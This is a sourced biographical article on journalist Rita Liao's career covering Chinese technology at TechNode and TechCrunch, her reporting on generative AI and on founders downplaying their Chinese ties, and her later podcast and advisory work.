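# Rita Liao: career of a technology journalist who covered China and Asia for TechCrunch

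## Who is Rita Liao, and how did she come to report on Chinese technology?

Rita Liao is a former technology journalist who covered China, and Asia more widely, for TechCrunch, an American news site about startups. She now advises founders on how to present their companies. By her own account, she began covering Chinese technology in 2017, and for five years she was the only TechCrunch writer assigned to cover China. Before becoming a journalist, she worked in public relations, promoting startup programmes in Asia for the venture capital firm SOSV.

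Most public information about how Liao came to report on Chinese technology comes from short biographical notes. Roush (2024), in *Liao moving to part-time role at TechCrunch*, outlined her path for Talking Biz News, a site that follows the careers of business journalists. AWE's *Rita Liao*, a speaker profile for a 2026 conference on augmented and virtual reality, gives some of the same information and adds her current work. The subjects of such notes usually supply the information themselves, so agreement between these two adds little independent confirmation. Liao gives the year she started and the length of her time as TechCrunch's China writer in *How My China Tech Beat Fell Apart*, a guest column for the newsletter ChinaTalk.

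| When | What | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| No date | Bowdoin College | Roush; AWE |
| No date | A documentary production company; a mindfulness retreat centre in New England | Roush |
| Before her reporting jobs | Communications for SOSV in Asia | Roush; AWE |
| 2017 | Starts covering Chinese technology | Liao |
| August to December 2017, at least | Writes for TechNode | Her articles, described below |
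| No date, probably 2018 | Writes for Tech in Asia | Roush, without the date |
| 2018 or early 2019 | Joins TechCrunch | An inference, explained below |
| March 2024 | Goes part-time at TechCrunch | Roush |
| By 2026 | Advises founders | AWE |

### Before journalism

Liao went to Bowdoin, a liberal arts college in Maine. Roush reports that she studied political science and visual arts, while AWE lists a BA in Government and Visual Arts. These are most likely the same degree, since some American colleges call political science "government". Neither account includes her graduation year.

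Liao's time at the documentary company and the retreat centre is harder to date. Roush says only "at one point", and doesn't name either organisation or say what Liao did there. Both would fit in the years just after college, before SOSV, but this is a guess.

Liao's time at SOSV is easier to place in her career, because Roush puts it before her writing for TechNode and Tech in Asia. SOSV is a US venture capital fund that runs accelerators, which are fixed-period programmes that give young companies money, training and contacts, usually in return for shares. Roush says Liao managed communications for the Asian accelerators, while AWE says she led PR and marketing for SOSV in Asia, a somewhat bigger job. The difference may only be the result of condensing a career into four lines.

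Neither account names the accelerators. SOSV's programmes in the region included Chinaccelerator, in Shanghai, and MOX. Chinaccelerator bills itself as the first startup accelerator in China and in Asia, and says it aims to help foreign internet startups enter China and Chinese ones expand abroad. It took in two groups of companies a year, focused mainly on e-commerce, financial technology, marketing data and education, and gave them three months of work with mentors, partners and investors. (Bowdoin College's *Chinaccelerator/SOSV Investment Intern*, an account by another Bowdoin student who interned there, gives the length as six months, so it may have changed over time.) A later description by Chinaccelerator, from October 2021, pairs it with MOX and divides their field into business and consumer technology. SOSV then managed more than $1 billion and held stakes in over 1,120 companies.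 An earlier, undated figure was $300 million, across six accelerators.

Liao's work probably included Chinaccelerator, though this is unconfirmed. If so, she worked among founders who were trying to enter the Chinese market or expand beyond it. Years later, Roush listed Chinese companies going global as one of Liao's special interests at TechCrunch. The earlier work may have led to that interest, but Liao does not connect the two in her column or explain there why she went from promoting startups to reporting on them.

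### TechNode and Tech in Asia

Liao chose a good time to report on Chinese technology. In 2017, American venture capital was pouring into China, investors in New York loved Chinese technology stocks, and people in Silicon Valley marvelled at how fast Chinese companies built products for mobile phones. Liao remembers eager readers in the West and sources in China who were willing to talk. Employees of the fast-growing firms even wanted foreign media to hold their bosses to account.

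The 2017 date does not quite fit AWE's profile, which credits her with "nearly a decade" of reporting on Chinese technology. She moved to part-time work in March 2024, about seven years after that date. Either she kept reporting for some time after the move, or "nearly a decade" is rounded up.

Liao's first dated articles are in TechNode, a China-based outlet that covers the country's technology companies, startups and investors in English and Chinese. TechNode traces its origin to 2007, when Lu Gang set out to tell readers outside China about the country's startup scene. It also serves the companies it writes about. The group now organises conferences, sells data and advice to corporations, and has a venture capital arm. Its published policy is to label sponsored content and to take no payment for opinions.

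The earliest of the articles, from 7 August 2017, is about Douban, a social network for people who care about films, books and music. A leaked email from its founder, Yang Bo, to his staff had just revealed that the company planned to sell shares on an overseas stock market. Liao (2017) reported that a person familiar with the matter had confirmed the email to TechNode. In it, Yang called for a "pragmatic" turn. The company would close loss-making products, including Dongxi, which it had once expected to make a lot of money, and form a new business group around Douban Time, the site's first paid content.

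She also added context that made the plan look difficult. Douban had tried for years to make money, with little success, and had last raised funds in 2011. Only 8.6% of people in an official survey had used its app in the previous six months, compared with 38.7% for the microblogging service Weibo and 84.3% for the messaging app WeChat. She also cited figures from the Chinese business magazine Caixin that Douban had 150 million registered users and 300 million monthly active users. These needed more explanation, because they are consistent only if active users include visitors without an account.

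The Rita Liao whose author page is China Film Insider's *Rita Liao* is the same person who wrote for TechNode. RADII, a site about Chinese youth culture, reprinted her article *With IPO plans, China's hipster social network Douban turns pragmatic* and credited it to TechNode. China Film Insider ran the same text as *With IPO Plans, China's Hipster Movie Review Site Turns Pragmatic*, also crediting TechNode. The China Film Insider piece is therefore a republication of her TechNode work, not evidence of another job.

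Nine days after the Douban story, TechNode (2017) published Liao's longer feature, *China's tech giants are following users back to their small city hometowns*, which RADII also reprinted. It starts with a question about why Kuaishou is so annoying, taken from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site with an educated, urban following. Kuaishou, also known as Kwai, is a short-video app that then had 150 million monthly users, over half of them in smaller cities. City people complained that it was vulgar, citing screenshots of users eating rats.

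Liao interviewed two people on the other side of that complaint. One was a 28-year-old sushi chef in Zhongshan, in southern China, whose sushi-making clips had drawn more than 100,000 followers. He was about to move back to his hometown because he could no longer afford housing where he worked. The other, Wang Xiaodou, had left school at the fourth grade and farmed near a small town in eastern China. Her husband filmed her digging potatoes and making dumplings, and half a million people followed her. Some thanked her for reminding them of their childhoods.

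She used their stories to argue that the next customers would come from smaller towns and cities. Official statistics showed the largest cities losing 1.71 million migrant workers to smaller towns between 2015 and 2016. Wage growth for migrants in the cities had dropped from 21.2% a year to 6.6% over five years, which took away much of the reason to stay. Technology companies were also turning to smaller cities. Tencent, which owns WeChat, had invested $350 million in Kuaishou that March. Weibo had arranged for makers of cheap phones to preinstall its app, and its monthly users grew by two thirds in a year, to 312 million, with most of the growth coming from smaller cities. The article documents Weibo's growth better than the idea that returning migrants in particular were driving the growth. Its evidence for that idea is national statistics and two personal stories, neither of which measures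 what migrants did with their phones.

On 18 December 2017, Liao published an early piece on AI, a short report on the AI 100. This is a yearly list of private AI companies chosen by the research firm CB Insights, which had picked from more than 2,000 candidates. Liao (2017) counted seven Chinese startups on the list, up from four the year before, while American companies held 76% of the places. Five of the seven Chinese startups were worth over $1 billion, and four of those had passed that mark within the year. ByteDance, then known for its personalised news app Toutiao, was the best-funded startup on the whole list, with $3.1 billion. The rest of the seven included two rivals in face recognition, Face++ and SenseTime, along with a maker of humanoid robots, a chip designer and an English-teaching app. She also found that only two of the four Chinese companies from 2016 had kept their places,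 so five of the seven were new.

At the bottom of these pages, she described her work as "Telling the uncommon China stories through tech." The Kuaishou feature fits that description best. The AI 100 report is routine news, and the Douban piece is somewhere in between because it covers a corporate leak, but at a company whose users took some pride in its lack of commercial sense.

Much less information is available about Liao's time at Tech in Asia. Willis Wee founded the site in Singapore in 2010, and it covers startups and their investors across Asia, with a focus on Southeast Asia. ChinaFile's *Tech in Asia* reproduces the site's July 2016 description of itself as a "media, events, and jobs platform for Asia's tech communities", with annual conferences in Singapore, Bangalore, Tokyo and Jakarta. The site was free to read until it introduced a subscription in October 2018. It covered China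 as one market among many, whereas TechNode focused entirely on China.

Roush mentions Tech in Asia before TechNode but dates neither, so his order may not be chronological. If Liao started covering the sector in 2017 and was at TechNode from August to December, the Tech in Asia job fits either in the first seven months of that year or in the longer period after it.

### The move to TechCrunch

TechCrunch was the largest of the three. Michael Arrington and Keith Teare started it in June 2005 to cover new internet companies, and its readers are mostly people who found, fund or work for startups. It runs Disrupt, a conference where young companies compete on stage for prize money. AOL bought the site in 2010, and the telecoms company Verizon later acquired it and still owned it when Liao arrived.

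Liao had already worked closely with TechCrunch's world at TechNode, which was TechCrunch's exclusive partner in China from 2013 to 2019 and organised its conferences there. TechNode's editor in chief, John Artman, looked back at one of these conferences, TechCrunch Shanghai, in a podcast episode whose page, dated 1 December 2017, included a link to Liao (Artman, 2017). The page doesn't make clear whether she spoke on the podcast, wrote about the conference or helped to run it. The partnership would have made her work easy for TechCrunch's editors to find, but nobody has said in print whether that is how she got the job.

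There is also no published date for when she joined TechCrunch. She was still writing for TechNode on 18 December 2017, according to the AI 100 article, so she probably joined in 2018 or later. In her column, Liao describes herself as TechCrunch's only China-focused writer for five years. She cites investment figures for 2023 there, so she is very unlikely to have finished it before the end of that year, and five years earlier is the end of 2018 or the start of 2019. She may have joined somewhat earlier if she first shared the subject with a colleague, since the five years cover only the time when she was the sole writer on it. The best estimate is that she joined in 2018, though early 2019 would also fit.

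## What did she cover at TechCrunch, and how did AI enter the beat?

At TechCrunch, Liao wrote first about technology companies inside China and later about Chinese founders building businesses abroad. She also covered many stories with no special connection to China, but readers and founders knew her as the site's Chinese face. AI was one of several industries she covered. Some founders, including some who ran AI companies, later asked her to play down their Chinese origins.

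Liao gives the fullest account of how the beat changed in her ChinaTalk column. She wrote it in hindsight to explain why the work had become so difficult, and the stages she describes overlap more than the order she presents them in suggests.

### From boom to mistrust

In the boom years, Liao competed with other reporters to break news about future unicorns (startups worth more than $1 billion). She also explained Chinese business models to Western readers. Her examples are WeChat's mini apps and Pinduoduo's social commerce. Mini apps run inside WeChat, so people can order food or book a taxi without installing another app. Pinduoduo, a shopping app, offered lower prices to customers who got friends to buy the same item, so its customers did much of its advertising. Her analyses of such models sometimes drew hundreds of thousands of views.

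Chinese companies were glad to be known as Chinese at that time. They told foreign investors about their "China edge", meaning affordable engineers, a culture of hard work and nearby suppliers.

Liao dates the change to 2019, when the US government put Huawei and its affiliates on the Entity List, which restricts exports of US technology to named foreign organisations. Huawei, which makes phones and telecoms equipment, relied on American chips and software. Liao describes the listing as a bar on access to US technology, although strictly it requires exporters to get a licence. Other Chinese firms that depended on the United States for technology, money or customers panicked, and their founders became warier of the foreign press. Liao acknowledges that suspicion of Huawei was older. A US House of Representatives committee had called the company a security threat in 2012.

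### The crackdown, and a new beat abroad

Beijing began its own campaign against the technology industry in late 2020. Regulators first stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Jack Ma's financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. They then turned to the ride-hailing company Didi, online education and video games. In 2021, the government barred tutoring companies from making a profit on school subjects and limited under-18s to about three hours of online games a week.

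This changed Liao's daily work. She had been finding out what the big companies were planning and looking for promising small ones, but now she watched regulators' websites for the next rule that might cripple an industry. She considered this important news and tried to explain its wider effects, but she found the work repetitive and demoralising.

To show how far investment fell, Liao cites figures from PitchBook, which tracks private investment, for the venture capital firm HongShan, formerly Sequoia Capital China. According to PitchBook, HongShan invested about $31 billion in 354 companies in 2021 and $4.17 billion in 86 companies in 2023, a fall of about 87% in money and 76% in the number of companies. The 2021 total looks too high for one firm's own spending, since HongShan raised only about $9 billion for new funds in 2022. PitchBook may have included other investors' money in the same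 funding rounds. The decline is still steep, but the crackdown was probably only part of the cause, because 2021 was a record year for venture capital worldwide and investment fell in other countries too.

Liao found a livelier subject in what she calls globalizing companies, firms with Chinese founders or roots that seek customers abroad. The online fashion retailer Shein and the video app TikTok were growing quickly outside China, and many smaller companies were trying to follow them. Her interest probably began before the regulatory crackdown, since she says she started following these founders more closely in 2020, and the crackdown began only late that year. The crackdown then probably gave her more reason to pursue the subject, which she presents as an escape from the regulatory news.

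She also edited *Attention Factory*, Matthew Brennan's 2020 book about TikTok and its owner ByteDance. Liao had written about ByteDance in 2017, and TikTok had since made the company the most prominent Chinese internet company to succeed abroad.

### Founders who did not want to be called Chinese

One evening in late 2020, soon after Liao began the new beat, a startup she had covered called and asked her to remove every mention of China from her article. It wanted to be known as a "global" company and argued that it shouldn't be called Chinese because it had a team in Silicon Valley. That team was a small group of marketing and research staff, and most of the engineers were in China.

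The company also had a variable interest entity (VIE) structure, which many Chinese startups use to work around limits on foreign investment. In a typical VIE, the founders set up an offshore holding company, often in the Cayman Islands, and foreign investors buy shares in it. The holding company owns a subsidiary in China, which signs contracts with a second Chinese company that belongs to the founders or other Chinese citizens and holds the licences foreigners may not own. The investors do not own this second company, but the contracts give the subsidiary control over it and a claim on its profits. A company with no operations in China would not need this structure, so the offshore parent did little to support the startup's claim.

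Liao refused to give way. She pointed out that Alibaba and Tencent had operated offices in the United States for years and still disclosed that their offshoots were Chinese. She asked the startup to respect her editorial independence and never heard from it again.

The next request, in late 2021, troubled her more. A founder asked her to delete the word "Chinese" from a few old stories because he feared it would scare off American customers. He had worked in Silicon Valley, then returned to China to start an AI business. After the pandemic and the crackdown, he turned to the American market, where customers were growing suspicious of Chinese technology. To reassure them, the company moved its legal home and its managers overseas and arranged the sale of shares held by Chinese investors. The founders also changed their nationality.

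The company was based in China when Liao covered it, so the description was accurate at the time. A dated note on the old stories could have told readers what had changed without altering the reporting. Liao doesn't say whether she edited the stories, but she says this was when she realised she could harm young companies simply by doing her job. Many other startups with Chinese founders later asked her to play down their ties to China.

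In the third incident, which Liao describes only as recent, an entrepreneur pitched his AI startup to TechCrunch. He agreed to her request for a call, then backed out at the last minute because he worried that her name in the byline would make the company look "too Chinese". The startup was registered in Delaware and sold mainly to Americans, but it worked from both Shanghai and California, and its founders were Chinese citizens. Liao was sorry to lose the story, but she was more troubled by her sense that he was probably right.

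She had to weigh telling readers the relevant facts against protecting companies from unfair suspicion. The parts of a founder's story that interested her most, such as their upbringing, their investors and where they found their engineers, all involved China. She could not explain how the company had succeeded without these details, but including them might help foreign governments or customers to treat an ordinary startup as a security threat.

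There is a good case for disclosure, which Liao had made to the first startup. TechCrunch's readers include investors and potential customers, who have practical reasons to ask where a company operates. China's intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so the location of a company's staff and data affects what the government can demand of it. An investor in a VIE also needs to know that the investment rests on contracts that a Chinese court might not enforce. One entrepreneur told Liao, "We work for no government." A reader replied beneath her column that the Communist Party has a hand in every Chinese company of any consequence. The reader offered only personal experience as evidence, but the legal risks apply even when a founder has no interest in politics.

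The case against the label "Chinese" is that it can refer to a founder's passport, a company's investors or the place where its engineers work, and these do not all carry the same risk. Once a company has moved its staff and ownership abroad, calling it Chinese may describe its founders' origins better than its business. Liao says journalists often have to make a subjective judgment about when a company has stopped being Chinese. Reporters can avoid part of the problem by giving specific facts, for example that a company is registered in Delaware and has engineers in Shanghai. This would not have satisfied the first startup, which wanted such facts removed.

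It is harder to tell how much damage the label did. Liao describes founders' fears and one company's expensive efforts to calm its clients, but she gives no example of a startup that lost a customer or an investor because of her articles. The companies clearly took the danger seriously, though some may have overestimated the effect of a single article.

### AI in her reporting

Two of these three incidents involved AI founders, which isn't enough to make AI her specialty. Her most substantial signed article on AI, *How China is building a parallel generative AI universe* (Liao, 2022), came out on 31 December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It surveyed Chinese companies working on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request.

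She began with image generators. The search company Baidu had built ERNIE-ViLG, a model with 10 billion parameters (the values a model adjusts during training), and trained it on 145 million images paired with Chinese text. Liao compared it with Stable Diffusion, a widely used Western model, by asking both for a picture of children eating shumai in New York's Chinatown. She had grown up eating dim sum and was looking for the Cantonese dumpling, which has a shrimp and pork filling in an open yellow wrapper. Stable Diffusion captured the restaurant but got the dumpling wrong. ERNIE-ViLG made a real kind of shumai, but one more common in eastern China. She called it a tie and suggested that each model reflected the pictures in its training data, which is plausible, though a single prompt can't establish it.

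Her other examples were Taiyi and Different Dimension Me. Taiyi was a smaller, open-source model from IDEA, a research lab in Shenzhen with local government backing, which Liao thought probably gave its researchers more freedom from commercial pressure. Different Dimension Me turned photographs into anime characters. Tencent made it for Chinese users, but it unexpectedly became popular in South America and elsewhere. People found that it handled photographs of Black and plus-size people badly, sometimes with offensive results.

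Liao then turned to the rules China had introduced for "deep synthesis", its term for technology that uses algorithms to generate text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The rules required users to verify their real names and banned them from making or spreading fake news with AI. Liao wrote that people would be more cautious if the authorities could trace prompts back to them, but the rules might also encourage more responsible use. Service providers would have to work out how to enforce them. She interviewed Yoav Shoham, founder of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, who found it interesting that China was among the first countries to try to regulate generative AI. He thought technologists, governments, social scientists and the people affected would have to work out the rules together.

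Much of the article described how people and companies made money from AI images. Some were stay-at-home mothers and others with no technical background, who posted wallpapers and emojis to earn advertising income, charged for downloads or sold their prompts. Manufacturers used AI to produce batches of designs for T-shirts and press-on nails, which cut design costs and shortened production. Two startups, Surreal and ZMO.ai, noticed that online sellers could not find foreign fashion models while China's borders were closed, and built software to generate them.

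Selling AI software to Chinese businesses looked harder. Some founders told Liao that businesses would pay for tools that brought a clear return, but many startups had complained to her over the years that Chinese companies were less willing than Western ones to pay for software subscriptions. One founder, speaking anonymously, said a competitor could steal a company's code overnight and hire dozens of cheap support staff to overtake it. Liao saw customers' reluctance to pay as one reason many Chinese software startups expanded overseas, which connected her AI reporting to her existing interest in globalizing companies.

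The last obstacle was chips, because the United States had begun restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China that autumn. An investor told Liao that many startups could manage without them because they built applications, while groups doing basic research would face slower and more expensive computing. Dou Shen, the head of Baidu's cloud business, was more confident. He had told investors that the effect would be "limited" because Baidu had stockpiled chips and could use its own, called Kunlun. He said that Kunlun chips had made text and image recognition 40% more efficient and cut costs by 20% to 30%. But he was reassuring shareholders, and recognising images is a different task from training a large generative model. Liao left open whether Chinese chips would give the country an advantage.

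Liao's article is more cautious than its title, which refers to a "parallel" universe. She wrote that it was too early to know how differently generative AI was developing in China and the West. Her evidence is strongest on regulation and the business software market, where conditions in China clearly differed.

The rules affected Apple's Chinese app store the following summer. In *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China*, Shen reported for the South China Morning Post that Apple had removed the apps two weeks before a new regulation on generative AI took effect. AppleMagazine's *Generative AI Apps Purged from China App Store* reproduces part of a letter from Apple to the developer of OpenCat, a removed app that gave users access to ChatGPT. Apple wrote that deep synthesis services needed permits, including a licence from China's industry ministry, and that ChatGPT did not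 have them. The letter had appeared in TechCrunch, but AppleMagazine does not name the reporter, so its article does not show whether the story was Liao's.

Another of her signed articles was close to AI, but its subject was computer graphics and tools for programmers. MIT News credits her with a TechCrunch report on Taichi Graphics, a startup founded by Yuanming Hu, an MIT graduate, and Ye Kuang. The company was building an online platform to make 3D content easier to create. It used an open-source programming language, also called Taichi, designed for 3D scenes that are mostly empty space.

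In February 2024, Roush listed Chinese companies going global and web3 projects with real-world applications as Liao's special interests. Web3 refers to products and services built on blockchains, the shared digital ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. Roush gave no examples of her web3 reporting and did not mention AI, although ChatGPT had made it one of the biggest subjects in technology news more than a year earlier. The omission suggests that she was better known for covering Chinese founders as they expanded abroad, whatever their companies made. His note was only a few lines long, though, so leaving out AI does not mean that she had lost interest in it.

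## What has she done since leaving TechCrunch?

Liao left TechCrunch between March and December 2024. That year she started a podcast about founders who work across borders, and by June 2026 she was advising founders on how to present their companies.

### The departure

Roush reported on 19 February 2024 that Liao would move to a part-time role in March. He didn't say why, or whether she had other work to go to. She had left TechCrunch by the time the newsletter ChinaTalk ran her guest column, since it introduced her as "a longtime reporter formerly at TechCrunch".

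ChinaTalk published Liao's column in late 2024. ChinaTalk's *Sitemap* (2024), which lists the year's posts from newest to oldest, places the column between a roundup of the year's best Chinese music and a post on mixed martial arts in China. ChinaTalk's *Arts + Culture* dates those two posts to 29 December and 22 November, respectively. ElevenReader, an app that reads texts aloud, dates the column to 11 December. The app's catalogue is not entirely reliable, as it also files the column under "Dystopian" and "Thriller", but its date fits the order of ChinaTalk's posts.

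That leaves a window of about nine months for her departure. The column is weak evidence that she did not leave right at the start. Liao wrote that she had "recently" met the AI founder who was pitching his startup to TechCrunch, and she also mentioned her podcast, which she launched in June. If she wrote both passages at about the same time, she was probably still handling pitches for the site in the spring or summer. But she may equally have drafted the column in pieces over several months.

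The date of her last TechCrunch byline would narrow the range further, but neither Roush nor ChinaTalk gives it. In the notes to a June 2024 podcast episode, Liao links to a TechCrunch article from that May about the sale of a food technology startup. She doesn't name its author, so the link doesn't prove she was still writing for the site.

In *How My China Tech Beat Fell Apart*, Liao explains why Chinese companies became harder to cover, but she does not discuss leaving TechCrunch. Only ChinaTalk's introduction to the column mentions her departure. The difficulties she describes may have contributed to it, or she may have left for an unrelated reason.

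ChinaTalk suited the piece, though most of what it publishes is rather different. Its posts from the same few weeks covered export controls on memory chips, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and humanoid robots. Liao wrote about the same conflict between the United States and China as a reporter whose sources had started to avoid her. One reader replied with a suggestion that she cover how companies cope with geopolitical tension and a fragmenting world economy, a subject on which she had interviewed a founder for her podcast five months earlier.

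### The podcast

On her podcast *Leapfrog*, Liao interviews entrepreneurs from outside what she calls the "American-centric bubble". The first episode came out on 10 June 2024, three months after she moved to part-time work. She left TechCrunch sometime from March to December, so it isn't clear whether she started the podcast before or after leaving.

Liao explained in her column why she started the podcast. She wrote that many of the founders she met had lived in several countries, ran operations around the world and had investors from all over. She thought traditional media had too little room or patience for such backgrounds, and so often failed to tell these stories fully and fairly. On the podcast, she would follow how founders moved across borders without labelling their nationality. She also wanted to include founders from other regions that got little coverage.

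There are nine numbered episodes, each lasting between about 30 and 45 minutes:

| Date | Guest | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2024 | Xin Yan | A blockchain-based digital residency system for Sierra Leone |
| 18 June 2024 | Winston Chi | Building and selling a food technology startup in the United States |
| 1 July 2024 | David Chang | Taking self-driving delivery vans to Japan |
| 15 July 2024 | Leah | Moving from China to Singapore to work in cryptocurrency |
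| 5 August 2024 | Emma Meng | Introducing Chinese electric cars to the United Arab Emirates |
| 4 September 2024 | Lucy Gao | Working at TikTok's US office, then starting a company |
| 25 October 2024 | Ada Liu | Helping Chinese game studios sell abroad |
| 23 December 2024 | Raven Gao | An AI tool for making anime characters |
| 17 February 2025 | Will Kurniawan | Leaving venture capital to buy small family businesses |

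Liao did not keep strictly to her plan of avoiding nationality. She put "Chinese" in the titles of the third and fourth episodes, and she introduced at least seven of the nine guests through their Chinese origins. Only Kurniawan, who grew up in Indonesia, clearly came from one of the other regions she had hoped to cover. But she now used the information differently. The word "Chinese" might be all that a potential customer remembered about a company from a short news article, whereas guests who had agreed to talk about growing up in China could use a half-hour interview to explain what it had to do with their work.

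Meng's interview presents those origins most favourably. Liao introduced her as the first Chinese student Cambridge had admitted to study French. Meng had worried about her grammar, but a teacher told her that reading Shakespeare and Baudelaire as a modern Chinese woman gave her a perspective her classmates lacked. By contrast, the founders who asked Liao to play down their Chinese ties had come to see their background as a commercial risk.

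Politics still came up often. Chang, who had left Baidu to found the self-driving company Whale Dynamic, told Liao that Chinese entrepreneurs now needed "a political science degree". He wanted to keep ties with both the United States and China. He was also expanding in Japan, which he considered the best springboard for Chinese founders going abroad. His case shows that a company can partly avoid the problem in her column by looking for customers in a third country, but Chang also described the difficulty of raising money from American investors.

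Leah moved her family as well as her cryptocurrency company, which had a team of 60 people around the world. She wanted clearer rules for the business and a freer education for her children. Liao described the move as part of a wider wave of emigration that Chinese internet users call *rùn*, after the English word "run". She cited United Nations figures showing that net emigration from China passed 300,000 in both 2022 and 2023, well above its level between 2011 and 2017. Those figures cover all emigrants and don't show how many were founders or worked in cryptocurrency.

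The first episode was also about blockchain, which fits the interest in practical web3 projects that Roush had noted a few months before. In it, Liao interviewed Xin Yan, who was studying electrical engineering in Israel when he heard about Bitcoin in 2017 and soon dropped out of his master's programme. His startup, EthSign, had funding from Sequoia Capital and was building a system to verify people's identities online. When Liao spoke to him, he was hoping to meet Sierra Leone's president within weeks, so the project was still a proposal to the government.

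AI became more prominent in the autumn. Lucy Gao's company makes TabbyML, an open-source coding assistant that businesses can run on their own computers. She previously worked for TikTok in Silicon Valley and came to doubt that AI was the main reason for its success. She gave more credit to *yunying*, usually translated as "operations", which at Chinese technology companies means large teams doing manual work to attract users and keep them active. One employee's experience is not enough to show how much TikTok owed to its staff and how much to its recommendation software.

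The seventh episode of Liao's *Leapfrog* returned to the effects of regulation. Beijing's restrictions on video games in the late 2010s had pushed many Chinese studios to look for players abroad. The studios had plenty of good developers but often struggled to market their games there. Ada Liu, who grew up in China and had worked in the North American games industry, founded a startup to help them. Her second business was an AI platform for producing game art.

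Raven Gao's interview covered the risks of AI in the most depth. His anime generator, PixAI, had more than 5 million users by December 2024, mostly in the United States and Japan. He and Liao discussed the lack of cultural variety in early AI models, a problem she had encountered two years earlier when she tested image generators on dumplings. Gao also warned against becoming emotionally attached to virtual characters, but admitted that it was hard to make such products safer without spoiling them for users. He hoped the technology could help Japan's badly paid anime artists, but he has a stake in it as PixAI's founder, and artists might reasonably worry that it would take their work instead.

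Liao released the first four episodes within five weeks, but the last three came about two months apart. In December, she apologised for the delay. The podcast service Podimo lists no episode after the February 2025 interview with Kurniawan.

### Advising founders

Liao now advises startup founders, whom she used to interview. AWE lists her as "Advisor / Strategy" and says she helps founders tell stories that reach users, investors and the media. She has relevant experience, having spent years deciding which startup pitches deserved an article and having edited *Attention Factory*, a book about TikTok that has appeared in more than ten languages.

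Two of her podcast guests had described the need for this kind of help. Chi told Liao that his biggest culture shock in the United States was how much people rewarded presentation, because he had grown up among people who expected merit to be recognized without it. He advised making a fundraising pitch simple enough for a grandfather to understand. Liu recommended *Building a StoryBrand*, Donald Miller's marketing book about making a company's message clearer. Liao has not said that these conversations led her to advisory work.

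Like her old job at SOSV, where she promoted startups in Asia, the work involves dealing with reporters on behalf of companies.

When a startup asked Liao to remove every mention of China from an article, she could refuse because the article was hers. Now that she advises companies, she can recommend openness, but the founder decides what to publish. She may be well placed to warn clients that reporters will notice if they leave out an office in Shanghai, though she hasn't explained publicly how she advises companies with Chinese roots.

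Her profile names no clients or employer. On AWE's *Speakers* list, nearly everyone else has an organisation beside their name, while Liao has only her title. This suggests she works independently, but she could be advising a company she chose not to name. The profile doesn't give a start date for the work or mention *Leapfrog* or any current journalism.

AWE, short for Augmented World Expo, is a trade event for extended reality (XR), which covers virtual reality, augmented reality and mixtures of the two. Northeastern University (2026) described it as the largest and longest-running gathering in the field. The 2026 event, held in Long Beach, California, from 15 to 18 June, had the theme "I, Spatial: Humans Empowered by Spatial AI" and included talks, product demonstrations and research posters. Companies also go there for publicity. AWE (2026) ran a startup pitch competition and compiled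 a roundup of the week's product launches for journalists, so a publicity adviser would have had many potential clients there.

AWE's organisers scheduled Liao for a half-hour session at 2 p.m. on the Gaming Stage, in a track on games and location-based entertainment (attractions people visit in person, such as virtual reality arcades). The track's sponsor was PICO, a virtual reality headset maker owned by ByteDance, the subject of *Attention Factory*. The sponsorship does not mean PICO was her client, and the connection may well be a coincidence.

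Liao probably shared her session with Kermit Shao, the chief executive of CubeVi, which is developing new ways for people to view and interact with digital content. Shao had earlier founded Speedata and taken it public in China. AWE lists the two for the same stage and the same half hour, and his name comes directly before hers in the list of speakers. However, Liao's profile doesn't give the title or day of her session, and the event lasted four days, so they may have been scheduled for the same time on different days. AWE does not describe CubeVi as her client. The listing also doesn't prove that she spoke, since speakers sometimes withdraw and organisers change their schedules.
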